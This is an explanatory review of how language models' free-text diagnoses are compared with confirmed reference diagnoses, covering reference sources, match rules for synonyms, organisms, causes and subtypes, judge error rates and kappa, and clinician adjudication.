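# Judging whether a model's free-text diagnosis matches the confirmed diagnosis

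## The confirmed diagnosis, the model's answer and the comparison between them

To find out how well a language model diagnoses, researchers give it the description of a patient whose disease doctors have already established and let it answer in ordinary medical language. The established disease is the reference diagnosis, and the model's answer is the candidate diagnosis. A judge, which may be a clinician, a program or a second language model, then decides whether the two diagnoses name the same disease. The criterion the judge applies is the match rule.

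Deciding whether two diagnoses match takes medical knowledge, because most diseases have several names and physicians can describe them in more or less detail. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one doctor who writes "bacterial endocarditis", an infection of the heart's inner lining, and another who writes "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus". Both doctors may treat the patient in the same way. The match rule determines whether the two answers count as a match, so it also affects the model's reported accuracy.

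### Where reference diagnoses come from

Much of this research draws on a teaching series in the New England Journal of Medicine, the clinicopathological conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Richard Cabot introduced them in 1923, and *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) collected 7,102 of the published cases. In each conference, an expert physician receives the patient's history and first test results, works through a differential diagnosis (the list of diseases that could explain the findings) and commits to one of them before the answer is revealed. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023) describes the cases as puzzles that generally end in a "definitive, pathology-confirmed diagnosis", meaning that laboratory examination of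 tissue or another sample established it. These diagnoses are about as firm as references get, but they can still be awkward to compare against. One case in the set that Nori and colleagues used ends in "Neonatal hypoglycaemia due to a biologically active teratoma", which names both a condition and its cause, and a model may identify only one of them.

Case reports in other medical journals are far more numerous. Clinicians write them, usually about a rare or complicated disease, and base the diagnosis on whatever evidence they had. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, started from 98,994 open-access reports, kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", used a language model to turn each into a case with a question and an answer, and filtered the result down to 14,489. In one case, a patient with Wilson disease, an inherited build-up of copper, developed psychosis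 after a liver transplant. The clinicians diagnosed schizophrenia after ruling out a return of the Wilson disease, a side effect of the drug tacrolimus, and substance use. No biopsy or culture could have confirmed this, so the reference diagnosis rests on expert opinion. Extraction by a model also introduces errors. Four physicians checked 100 of the cases and found the final diagnosis faithful to the article and reasonably inferable from the case in 92%. In the other 8%, a sensible answer could fail to match because the reference diagnosis misrepresented the article or could not reasonably be inferred from the case.

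Hospital records are the largest source of diagnoses, but those diagnoses are the most loosely confirmed. A discharge diagnosis sums up the whole stay, including results that arrived days after admission, and hospital staff often record it as a billing code. For this reason, *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids discharge diagnoses. It takes 154,834 emergency visits that ended in admission and uses the diagnoses billed for the emergency visit itself. Even so, when a language model checked all 242,729 diagnoses against the evidence available at admission, it classified only 32.7% as fully supported, 37.0% as partly supported and 30.4% as unsupported. An unsupported diagnosis may well be true, since the culture that proved it may have come back later or another hospital may have done the scan. But a model could not work it out from the early record, and *EarlyDx* leaves such diagnoses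 out of the scoring.

How firmly the reference diagnoses are established can also vary within a single dataset. Buckley and colleagues tested their diagnostic system, Dr. CaBot, on 72 referral letters to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for patients who remain undiagnosed after extensive work-up. The network diagnosed 26 of these patients by evaluating them. For the other 46, it only suggested a disease or gene after reading their records. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 13 of the 26 evaluated cases (50.0%) and 33 of the 46 others (71.7%), so it agreed more often with the unconfirmed references. Perhaps this is because the network's reviewers and the model were both working from written documents, though the groups are small and may differ in difficulty.

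### From answer options to free text

For a long time, the usual test was multiple choice. The model picks a letter and a program compares it with the answer key, so nobody has to judge whether the answer is correct. This format has become less useful, partly because the best models now score close to the maximum. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, measured 94.7% on questions from the American medical licensing examination, against 87.0% for human experts. Multiple choice also differs from practice, because a physician with a new patient has no list of options. A model that recognises the right answer among four may be unable to produce it without the list.

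Experiments that remove the options suggest that this happens often. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models 2,576 examination questions with and without the answer choices. Mean accuracy was 82.3% with the choices and 50.9% without them, and every model's accuracy fell by roughly 24 to 40 percentage points. *ROUNDS* (2026) reports a smaller average fall, from 76.9% to 57.0%, but on one set of skin cases accuracy fell from 79.7% to 44.3%. In *DiagnosisArena* (2025), OpenAI's older model o1 scored 61.90% with options and 31.09% without.

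Only the free-text score depends on a judge, so a judge that rejects too many good answers would widen these gaps. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, an independent expert agreed with the judge on 49 of 50 verdicts, so a 31-point drop is unlikely to be mostly judging error. Multiple choice also doesn't favour every model in every task. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, studied triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care, and found that the format improved performance for some models and worsened it for others.

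Free text brings back the problem that answer keys had removed. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the number of valid phrasings and the expertise needed to recognise them. The simplest program for comparing two diagnoses checks whether their characters are identical. Even if it ignores capitals and punctuation, it fails to match "CAD" with "coronary artery disease", an example from Li and colleagues in which both terms name the same disease. A program that accepts similar-looking answers makes other mistakes, since "type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes" are different diseases whose names differ by one character.

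### The comparison as a function

Whoever or whatever does the comparing, the task has the form of a function:

$$v = J(r, c, x)$$

Here $r$ is the reference diagnosis, $c$ is the candidate diagnosis, and $x$ is the text of the case, which only some judges receive. The verdict $v$ can be a yes or no, a grade, or a number.

McDuff and colleagues gave Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model from Google, the predicted and true diagnoses and asked whether the prediction was correct, yes or no. The prompt included neither the case text nor a match rule, so Med-PaLM 2 had to decide what "correct" meant. Nori and colleagues gave their judge, OpenAI's model o3, the full case file and a rubric written by physicians, and it returned a grade from 1 to 5. They set the cut-off, the lowest grade that counts as correct, at 4, reasoning that treatment would stay largely the same for answers graded 4 or 5. In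 *EarlyDx*, a visit can have several diagnoses, so the judge pairs the model's list with the recorded list and returns the number of pairs that match.

Seeing the case can change the judge's verdict. For example, whether it matters that an answer omits the organism may depend on what treatment the patient has already received. Processing the answer before it is judged can also change the verdict. Dr. CaBot writes a long prose discussion, and Buckley and colleagues had a language model extract up to ten diagnoses from it for scoring. If the extraction omits the right diagnosis, the judge will reject a correct answer.

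### False accepts and false rejects

A judge makes a false accept when its verdict is "match" on an answer that the chosen standard rejects, and a false reject when its verdict is "no match" on an answer that the standard accepts. The standard is usually a panel of clinicians, so a verdict that counts as an error with one panel might count as correct with another. A judge is lenient if most of its errors are false accepts and strict if most are false rejects.

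When physicians checked Nori and colleagues' judge on 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with it on five, and in four of those they thought it had rejected a correct answer. This suggests that the judge is strict, though five cases is a small sample. Buckley and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4.1, with physicians' annotations of 1,467 differential diagnoses and report 86% accuracy, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient in the other 14%.

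The direction matters for the score. Suppose a model is truly correct in a share $a$ of cases, the judge rejects a share $\beta$ of its correct answers, and accepts a share $\alpha$ of its wrong ones. The reported accuracy is then

$$a(1-\beta) + (1-a)\alpha$$

If a judge rejects 10% of correct diagnoses and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, a model that is right in 20% of cases scores 26%, and a model that is right in 80% scores 74%. The errors shrink the real difference between the models from 60 percentage points to 48.

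Researchers sometimes check a judge against another judge instead of against clinicians. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, note that agreement with a gold standard is often called validity, and agreement between two raters reliability. Li and colleagues did both kinds of check. A second language model counted the same number of matches as the judge in 89.7% of 6,975 predictions, and a manual review of 100 predictions agreed with the judge's count in 94%. The manual review is stronger evidence despite its small sample, because two language models can make the same mistake.

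### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict, includes agreement by luck. Two raters who each say "match" nine times out of ten will agree most of the time even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned verdicts at random while keeping their own rate of "match" verdicts. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. By a common convention, values above 0.6 indicate high agreement and values below 0.4 indicate poor agreement.

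The following table applies numbers from an example by Shankar and Bangdiwala to 100 model answers, each with one verdict from a clinician panel and one from a judge.

| | Judge: match | Judge: no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel: match | 40 | 9 (false rejects) | 49 |
| Panel: no match | 6 (false accepts) | 45 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The panel and the judge agree on 40 + 45 = 85 answers, so $P_o$ is 0.85. By chance, both verdicts would be "match" in 0.49 × 0.46 of cases and "no match" in 0.51 × 0.54, which adds up to a $P_e$ of 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

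Now suppose the model under test is much better, and the panel accepts 90 of its 100 answers. The judge accepts 80 of those 90 and 5 of the 10 that the panel rejects. Raw agreement is again 85%, but chance agreement rises to 0.78 because both raters accept most answers, so kappa drops to 0.32. In a third example from Shankar and Bangdiwala, the raters agree on 90% of cases and kappa is −0.05.

When most cases fall into one category, kappa can be low even though raters usually agree. Statisticians call this a paradox. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three raters classify 57 clinical trials, nearly all of which belonged to one category. The raters agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues report that the effect becomes noticeable once one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases, and they recommend another coefficient,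 AC1, which stays closer to raw agreement.

That advice is doubtful for judging diagnoses. In the second example the judge accepted half of the wrong answers, and in the third, read the same way, it accepted all five. Kappa is rightly low in both examples, while AC1 is 0.81 and 0.89. But when there are only a few wrong answers, one or two verdicts can change kappa a lot. The four counts in the table are more useful than either coefficient, and where a study gives only kappa, it helps to know how many of the answers were correct. Nori and colleagues report a kappa of 0.70 for their best system's answers and 0.87 for human physicians' answers, with a judge that agreed with the checking physicians on about 96% of all the answers.

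### A score as a training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it writes. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, reads a case and writes an answer, often several. A program gives each answer a number, the reward. Over many thousands of rounds, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with high rewards more probable and answers with low rewards less probable. Wu and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce reasoning drawn from the case reports and the judge is used only afterwards, to measure the result. In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdict can supply the reward, by formulas that differ between studies. A false accept then makes a wrong answer more likely, and a false reject makes a right one less likely.

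The method works most simply where a program can check the answer, for example by comparing the final number of a mathematics problem with the solution or running a piece of code against tests. Wu and colleagues contrast medicine with both fields, partly because a diagnosis also needs sound reasoning behind it. A case with a confirmed diagnosis is checkable in part because it provides a reference, but comparing the model's answer with that reference takes judgement. In the transplant case, where the reported diagnosis was schizophrenia, a small Llama model answered "post-liver-transplant psychosis" before its fine-tuning. Both diagnoses fit a patient who has psychosis and a transplanted liver. To reject the model's answer, a judge has to know that it attributes the psychosis to the transplant and that a diagnosis of schizophrenia does not.

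## How a correct answer can differ from the reference: synonyms, causes, organisms and subtypes

In the transplant case, the reference diagnosis and the model's answer match on the symptoms but differ on the cause. Other pairs of diagnoses differ only in wording, describe one disease at different levels of detail, or name two closely related diseases. A match rule needs to cover all of these, but many published rules cover only some.

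We can tell these differences apart more easily by treating each diagnosis as a set of patients. Let $P(d)$ be the set of patients to whom diagnosis $d$ correctly applies, with $r$ for the reference and $c$ for the candidate as before.

- If $P(c) = P(r)$, the two are synonyms, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction".
- If $P(r) \subset P(c)$, the candidate is broader, such as "lung cancer" for small-cell lung cancer.
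- If $P(c) \subset P(r)$, the candidate is narrower, such as "small-cell lung cancer" for lung cancer.
- If the two sets don't overlap but both lie inside a larger disease group, the diagnoses are siblings, such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes.

If the reference diagnosis is true, a broader candidate is also true but less informative, while a sibling (a different subtype of the same disease) is false. A narrower candidate may be true or false, and you can't tell which from the reference alone. For example, a patient with lung cancer may or may not have the small-cell kind.

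### Synonyms, eponyms and abbreviations

Synonyms often have no words in common, so the judge has to know both names. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,387 examination cases into conversations between a model and a simulated patient, and its instructions to the judge include the pair "kidney stone" and "nephrolithiasis". Eponyms, which are diseases' names taken from people, can fall out of use. Older case reports, for example, use "Wegener's granulomatosis" for what doctors now call granulomatosis with polyangiitis. Abbreviations can be ambiguous. "MS" may stand for multiple sclerosis or for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, so the judge needs the case to tell which one the writer meant.

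Two different diseases can also have names that differ by only a few letters. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied how a doctor's opinion changes a model's diagnosis. They told their judge that "AL amyloidosis" and "light-chain amyloidosis" are the same disease, but that "AL amyloidosis" and "ATTR amyloidosis" are different ones. The letters identify the protein that builds up in the patient's organs.

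*End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that requires the core disease name to match character for character. This rule distinguishes AL from ATTR amyloidosis, but on its own it would also reject "kidney stone" when the reference is "nephrolithiasis".

Some terms treated as synonyms differ in breadth. The judging prompt in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025) lists "upper respiratory tract infection" and "common cold" as equivalent, but in English the first term also covers infections of the throat and sinuses. The original prompt is in Chinese, though, and the terms may be closer in Chinese medical usage. To allow for diseases with several names, *Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (2026) counts a candidate as correct if it is a parent (broader) or child (narrower) concept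 of the reference. A broader category is not another name for the disease, so this rule accepts answers that no list of synonyms would include.

### Disease and organism: the endocarditis example

Nori and colleagues use their endocarditis example to argue that a judge should look past wording, because both doctors could "arrive at identical treatment decisions". If the reference is endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus* (*S. aureus*) and the candidate is "bacterial endocarditis", the candidate is broader than the reference rather than a synonym for it, because streptococci, enterococci and other bacteria also cause endocarditis.

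The claim that treatment would be identical holds for the first days but becomes doubtful afterwards. If a very sick patient may have endocarditis, doctors usually take blood cultures and start antibiotics against several likely bacteria before the laboratory has identified one. At that point the two physicians could well prescribe the same drugs. Once the culture grows *S. aureus*, doctors generally use flucloxacillin, nafcillin or cefazolin for strains that methicillin-type drugs can kill, and vancomycin or daptomycin for resistant strains. For many streptococci they use penicillin or ceftriaxone. A doctor who knew only that the endocarditis was bacterial couldn't choose among these drugs.

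The claim is defensible because doctors treat from the whole chart, which contains the culture result whether or not the diagnosis repeats it. Two physicians who have read the result will treat the patient alike even if one writes the shorter label. It is harder to give a language model the same benefit of the doubt, because a model that omits the organism may have taken it for granted or may never have identified it. In Nori and colleagues' test, the model has to request each finding from a second language model. The record of the conversation therefore shows whether the model ordered a blood culture, but a judge that compares only the two labels can't use that information.

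The pair is a borderline case under their rubric. An answer can lack a secondary detail and still pass if management stays largely the same, but it fails if it contains a major error about the cause that would change the work-up or prognosis. Omitting the organism meets the criterion for passing before the culture result is available, but arguably meets the criterion for failing afterwards.

A single answer can differ from the reference in several ways. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* discusses a New England Journal of Medicine case in which the final diagnosis was *S. aureus* infection of the blood and of a vascular graft, an artificial blood vessel. GPT-4's fourth suggestion was infective endocarditis of the aortic valve. The paper calls this similar to the correct diagnosis but notes that it doesn't identify *S. aureus*.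 The answer also puts the infection on a heart valve instead of the graft. A judge who accepts the missing organism still has to decide whether to accept the different site, which may matter more because an infected graft may need its own surgery.

A model may also name the organism without the disease, for example "*S. aureus* infection" for *S. aureus* endocarditis. *TrustMed-RL* (2026), which trains a diagnostic model by reinforcement learning, gives 0.85 for the right disease with a missing or wrong detail and 0.50 for a constituent of the reference, such as the organism alone. "Bacterial endocarditis" would therefore score 0.85 and "*S. aureus* infection" 0.50. The lower score for the organism alone makes medical sense because *S. aureus* also causes skin abscesses, and treatment for an abscess would be far from enough for an infected heart valve.

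### Manifestation and underlying cause

Many reference diagnoses join a condition to its cause with the words "due to". One example from Lopez and colleagues is disseminated intravascular coagulation (uncontrolled clotting throughout the bloodstream) due to the bite of a carpet viper. This diagnosis covers only patients who have both the clotting disorder and the bite, so "disseminated intravascular coagulation" or "snakebite" alone is broader than the reference. Sepsis and cancer can cause the same clotting disorder, so a doctor who didn't know about the bite would have no reason to give antivenom.

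Lopez and colleagues' instructions for this comparison therefore require both parts. The cause may be somewhat less specific than in the reference, so "viper bite" or "snake envenomation" passes, but "poisoning" fails. The judge may treat a cause as optional if it is a general factor such as dehydration or stress.

Requiring the cause works less well when the reference itself is uncertain about it. In another case in *Systematic benchmarking*, the reference diagnosis was "pregnancy-associated myocardial infarction, probably due to spontaneous coronary-artery dissection" (a tear in the wall of an artery that supplies the heart). A strict grader would reject "myocardial infarction in pregnancy" because it omits a cause that the doctors thought only probable. GPT-4 instead suggested peripartum cardiomyopathy and heart failure from severe pre-eclampsia. These might look close to a non-specialist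 because both are heart problems connected with pregnancy and childbirth, but neither is the reference disease.

In radiology, the cause of a finding can decide whether it is urgent. *RadMatch* (2026), which compares radiology reports finding by finding, gives the example of a widened bile duct. This is often harmless after gallbladder removal, but if the cause is a mass in the head of the pancreas, it may be cancer. *RadMatch* classifies confusing the two causes as a major error, although both reports describe the same abnormality.

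*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) uses a much more permissive standard. Under its prompt, two diagnoses are similar if one is a laboratory indicator of the other. On a literal reading, "high blood sugar" would match diabetes, although steroid drugs can also raise blood sugar in people without diabetes. The answer may therefore describe the test result correctly without establishing the diagnosis.

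### Missing site, stage or complication

A diagnosis can also specify where the disease is, how far it has advanced and what it has led to. In a second set of instructions, used for another step of their study, Lopez and colleagues tell the judge to ignore most of these details. Under their base-entity rule, two labels are equivalent if they describe the same core disease and differ only by modifiers. These are severity, acuity (whether the illness is sudden or long-standing), site or extent, left or right side, pregnancy or recent childbirth, and complications. In their example, "severe postpartum endometritis with parametrial abscess and sepsis" is equivalent to "endometritis", an infection of the lining of the womb. The longer diagnosis adds a collection of pus beside the womb and a life-threatening reaction to the infection.

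Other instructions treat some of the same details as essential. *Mind the Rarities* (2026), a study of rare skin diseases, tells the judge to accept standard specifiers but to count a different body site or causative organism as a real discrepancy. *RadMatch* counts confusing acute with chronic blood clots in the lung, or an acute with a healed fracture, as a major error. These choices depend partly on specialty. A radiology report is largely meant to describe where an abnormality is and how recent it looks, so a judge that ignored site and acuity would ignore much of the report.

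It also matters whether the candidate omits a detail or gets it wrong. "Kidney cancer" doesn't specify which kidney has the tumour, but the scan will show it. If the tumour is in the right kidney, "cancer of the left kidney" is false and could lead to an operation on the wrong side. The base-entity rule accepts both answers because it ignores the side. *TrustMed-RL* also treats them alike, since its 0.85 level covers details that the candidate "omits or misstates".

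The opposite problem arises when the candidate adds details that the reference lacks. The character-matching program in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training* allows added modifiers such as "recurrent", "congenital", "bilateral", "Stage 4" and "Type I" when the reference is more general. A type number often distinguishes one disease from another, as in diabetes, so accepting an added one could count a guess about the subtype as correct.

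### Broader, narrower and sibling diagnoses

Published instructions differ most openly on how specific an answer should be. *MeDxAgent* (2026) accepts a candidate that is a more specific subtype of the reference and rejects one that is broader. *Note2Chat* (2026) also favors narrower answers over broader ones. This is attractive because a narrower answer includes everything in the reference, but the detail it adds may be wrong. If the reference is "pneumonia" and the candidate is "tuberculous pneumonia", the *Note2Chat* judge is given only the two labels and should accept the candidate, even if the patient had an ordinary bacterial pneumonia. Nori and colleagues also give their top grade to a more specific answer, but only if nothing it adds is incorrect, and their judge has the case file to check this.

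*Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs* and *How to Evaluate Medical AI* accept answers that are broader or narrower than the reference. This rule needs a limit, because every disease belongs to some category too broad to be informative. Mohamed and colleagues reject "infection" for "bacterial meningitis". When checking whether a model's list includes the right disease, Lopez and colleagues accept a broader term if it is still clinically useful. "Vasculitis", inflammation of the blood vessels, therefore passes for Takayasu arteritis, which is one form of it, but "infection" fails for tuberculosis. This test is sensible, but it gives the judge a lot of discretion over the terms in between. Other studies set the limit with a catalogue of disease codes. *GuideSkill* (2026), for example, counts any two diagnoses as a match if they share a three-character code.

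At the other extreme, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* scores both broader and narrower labels as incorrect. The instructions in *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026), which tests models in Brazilian Portuguese, define a correct diagnosis as identical or clinically equivalent to the reference and an incorrect one as wrong or unrelated. A broader label, such as "vasculitis" for Takayasu arteritis, is neither equivalent nor unrelated, so the judge has to score it without guidance.

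Genetic syndromes show why some researchers merge subtypes. Loeys-Dietz syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, has six genetic forms. *Consistent Performance of GPT-4o in Rare Disease Diagnosis Across Nine Languages* counts the syndrome and any of these forms as equivalent. Recognising the syndrome from the patient's features is most of the clinical work, and a genetic test can identify the form. But a laboratory testing a relative needs to know which gene to examine.

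Merging subtypes in this way can also make siblings, meaning different subtypes of one disorder, match. *TrustMed-RL* gives siblings 0.85, the same credit as a parent or child term. *MeDxAgent* rejects them, using type 1 and type 2 diabetes as its example. The case for rejection is strong when the subtypes have different causes or treatments. A doctor given a broader answer can still test for the subtype, but a doctor given the wrong subtype may think no further test is necessary.

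*ASCENT* (2026) avoids a forced choice by giving "overly specific" and "overly broad" answers their own classes. Its results suggest these classes are hard to apply. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 classified the same 313 pairs and agreed on 84%. Of the 24 answers GPT-4.1 called overly broad, GPT-5.2 gave the same label to only 6, and it moved 7 to the best class and 9 to the worst. Of the 51 GPT-4.1 called overly specific, GPT-5.2 kept 25 and moved 21 to the best class. These two groups account for 44 of the roughly 50 disagreements.

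### Three match rules

Most of these instructions lean towards one of three match rules, although few studies state one outright.

Under a *same disease entity* rule, such as the base-entity rule, the judge accepts a candidate that names the same disease as the reference, regardless of any further details in either. This rule suits a researcher who wants to know whether the model recognised the disease at all. But medicine has no single definition of "one disease". Doctors define endocarditis by the part of the body, tuberculosis by the organism, Loeys-Dietz syndrome partly by its genes and many cancers by the appearance of the tissue. Whether *S. aureus* endocarditis is a separate disease or endocarditis with a modifier is largely a matter of convention.

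Under a rule of *same management*, the judge asks whether a doctor who relied on the candidate would treat the patient roughly as the reference requires. Nori and colleagues and *RadMatch* both use this idea. Of the three rules, it is the closest to what matters for the patient, and it explains why a small difference in wording can be serious. But the judge has to know the treatments, and the verdict can change when they do. Two subtypes that receive the same drug today will stop matching if a trial finds a better drug for one of them. On its own, the rule would also accept wrong diseases. For example, a model that confuses two viral infections has made a mistake even if both need only rest and fluids. Nori and colleagues limit this problem by also requiring the core disease to be correct.

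A rule of *same level of detail* accepts only synonyms. It leaves the judge little discretion, which makes scores easier to reproduce. The orthopaedic study uses a rule of this kind but lists it as a limitation, because a doctor who identifies only the broad family of a rare disease may still refer the patient to a specialised centre or order the right genetic test. The rule also makes a model's score depend on how much detail the reference happens to include. "Endocarditis" would be correct if the hospital records short diagnoses, but wrong if it records the organism.

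Any pair that passes the level-of-detail rule should pass the other two, since synonyms name the same disease and so need the same treatment. The entity and management rules can disagree in either direction. The two viral infections match on management but not on entity. Types A and B of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, can be considered the same disease at two sites, but their management is very different. Type A involves the part of the aorta nearest the heart and usually requires emergency surgery, while type B lies further along and doctors often treat it with drugs first.

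### The same pair under different instructions

Suppose a model answers "endometritis" and the reference is severe postpartum endometritis with abscess and sepsis. Under the base-entity rule, this is a match because the two labels differ only by modifiers. Mohamed and colleagues, however, tell their judge to reject a broader category that doesn't uniquely imply the reference. Under that instruction, the answer is not a match because "endometritis" implies neither an abscess nor sepsis.

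The conflict is only partial, because Mohamed and colleagues also tell judges to accept "pneumonia" for "community-acquired pneumonia", and "stroke" for "ischemic stroke" when nothing suggests bleeding, on the grounds that the core diagnosis is the same. A judge could accept "endometritis" for the same reason. The examples in the instructions cover small differences in specificity, like the one in pneumonia, and very large ones, like "infection" for bacterial meningitis. The endometritis pair falls between them, so two careful judges could follow the instructions and reach different verdicts.

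The contradiction is harder to avoid with aortic dissection. *RadMatch* lists confusing type A with type B as an example of a major error, but the base-entity rule, read literally, makes the two types equivalent because the judge must ignore differences of site. The same contradiction arises with acute and chronic blood clots, since acuity is also on the list of modifiers to ignore.

Even within Lopez and colleagues' study, the two sets of instructions conflict. Under the base-entity prompt, the judge must not equate an umbrella category with a specific subtype, so "vasculitis" should fail as a match for Takayasu arteritis. The other prompt accepts that match. It also splits a reference at words such as "with" and "complicated by" and requires the answer to include every diagnosable part. For the endometritis reference, the answer would also have to include the abscess and the sepsis.

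The disagreement between the prompts does less harm because they serve different purposes. One checks whether the correct diagnosis appears anywhere in a model's list. The base-entity prompt sorts the model's final choice into one of four options: the correct diagnosis, two wrong diagnoses selected in advance, or none of these. To sort "endometritis" correctly, the judge only has to recognize that it is closer to the endometritis case than to the two wrong diagnoses. The same leniency would matter more in an open comparison, where the judge has to decide whether the answer is good enough on its own.

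### References more specific than the evidence

A strict match rule assumes that the model could have worked out every detail in the reference. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of advanced reasoning versus baseline large-language models for histopathological diagnosis*, had to deal with cases where this was impossible. They showed GPT-4o and o3 two to five microscope images from each of 459 cases in two textbooks on diseases of the mouth and jaw. The images didn't reveal where in the body the tissue came from, and some diseases look alike under the standard stain.

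Two specialist pathologists graded the answers on what was visible in the stained tissue. They ignored the anatomical site, so a lymphoepithelial cyst of the mouth and one of the neck both counted as correct. They also accepted "epidermoid cyst" for "orthokeratinized odontogenic cyst" because the two can't be told apart in stained tissue, even though they are different diseases with different origins. That pair could fail any of the three match rules.

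Even with these allowances, o3 was correct in 31.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 18.7%. A general pathologist was correct in 28.3% of a subset of 92 cases. The results don't separate out the answers that passed only because of the allowances, so we can't tell how much the allowances raised the scores. The allowance for the two cysts may also have been somewhat generous, because the prompt told the model which textbook chapter the case came from. A chapter on cysts that arise from tooth-forming tissue would have given the model a clue that wasn't in the slide.

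Another solution is to remove such cases before testing. Lopez and colleagues started with 78 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, and a clinician excluded 17 of them, mainly because the opening description lacked information needed to reach the diagnosis, such as a decisive laboratory result that came later, or because it included the patient's death. Li and colleagues similarly leave unsupported diagnoses out of the scoring, as described above. Exclusion keeps the match rule simple, but it removes cases in which the early evidence supports a less specific answer.

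In the endocarditis example, the case description might end before the blood culture result. The evidence then supports only "infective endocarditis", and a model that adds *S. aureus* is guessing, though sensibly, because the organism is a common cause. If the reference names *S. aureus*, the guess is marked correct and the more careful answer wrong under a rule that requires the same level of detail. A clinician could avoid this by shortening the reference to what the case supports before anyone judges the answers. But that takes a separate decision for every case, and judges would still need a rule for answers that are more specific than the shortened reference.

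### Verdicts by type of difference

The table applies the three match rules to the main types of difference. Each entry includes any information beyond the two labels that the verdict depends on.

| Difference | Reference | Candidate | Same disease entity | Same management | Same level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, eponym or abbreviation | Nephrolithiasis | Kidney stone | Match | Match | Match |
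| Organism missing | Endocarditis due to *S. aureus* | Bacterial endocarditis | Depends on whether the organism defines the disease | Match before the culture result, doubtful after it | No match |
| Organism without the disease | Endocarditis due to *S. aureus* | *S. aureus* infection | No match | No match | No match |
| Syndrome without the subtype | One genetic form of Loeys-Dietz syndrome | Loeys-Dietz syndrome | Match if the forms count as one disease | Depends on whether care differs by gene | No match |
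| Manifestation without the cause | Disseminated intravascular coagulation due to viper bite | Disseminated intravascular coagulation | Depends on whether the cause defines the disease | No match | No match |
| Complication missing | Endometritis with abscess and sepsis | Endometritis | Match | No match if the complications need their own treatment | No match |
| Different site | Type A aortic dissection | Type B aortic dissection | Match if site is only a modifier | No match | No match |
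| Candidate broader | Takayasu arteritis | Vasculitis | No match | Depends on whether treatment differs between forms | No match |
| Candidate narrower | Lung cancer | Small-cell lung cancer | Match if the case supports the subtype | Match if the case supports the subtype | No match |
| Sibling subtype | Type 1 diabetes | Type 2 diabetes | No match | No match | No match |

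## Clinicians as judges of the match

When a match rule leaves room for judgement, researchers usually ask physicians to decide, and they test programs and language models that judge matches against the physicians' verdicts. If two physicians often disagree about whether an answer matches, researchers can measure another judge's accuracy only roughly by comparing it with either of them.

### From blinding to the final grade

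*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, with two physicians on 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. Each model and physician listed up to five possible diagnoses at triage, again after the emergency physician's assessment, and again on admission to a ward or intensive care. A 2024 preprint of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, describes the adjudication step by step.

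Two senior internists, Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman, first established the reference diagnoses. Each read the patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and wrote down a final diagnosis. They settled any differences in person.

The team then hid who had written each list. Doctors and language models write differently. For example, a doctor may write "PE" where a model writes "pulmonary embolism". So a program extracted the individual diagnoses, a language model on a local computer spelled out the abbreviations, and every answer became a plain ranked list. Since this processing could change an answer's meaning, an emergency physician compared 100 processed lists with the originals. The meaning was the same in 99. The other had turned into a list of follow-up tests, and the team redid it by hand.

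Kanjee and Rodman graded each list using the Bond score, which runs from 0 to 5 according to how close the list comes to the reference. When their grades differed, they discussed the list until they agreed on a final grade. The reported accuracy is the share of lists with a final grade of 4 or 5. At triage, accuracy was 67.1% for o1, and 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians.

The graders also guessed whether a person or a model had written each list. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%, so Brodeur and colleagues consider the blinding successful. But the first grader named the source correctly for 15.2%. If that is a share of all the lists, this grader guessed on 16.4% of them and was right more than nine times out of ten. The grader could evidently still recognize the source of some lists. These were a small minority, so bias towards or against AI is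 unlikely to explain all of o1's lead at triage.

Blinding is simpler when every answer comes from a model. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, two physicians from the specialty that had treated the patient received plain-text answers from seven models, labelled "Model A" to "Model G", in a new random order for each case. If they disagreed, they searched the literature and reached a consensus with a third, more senior specialist.

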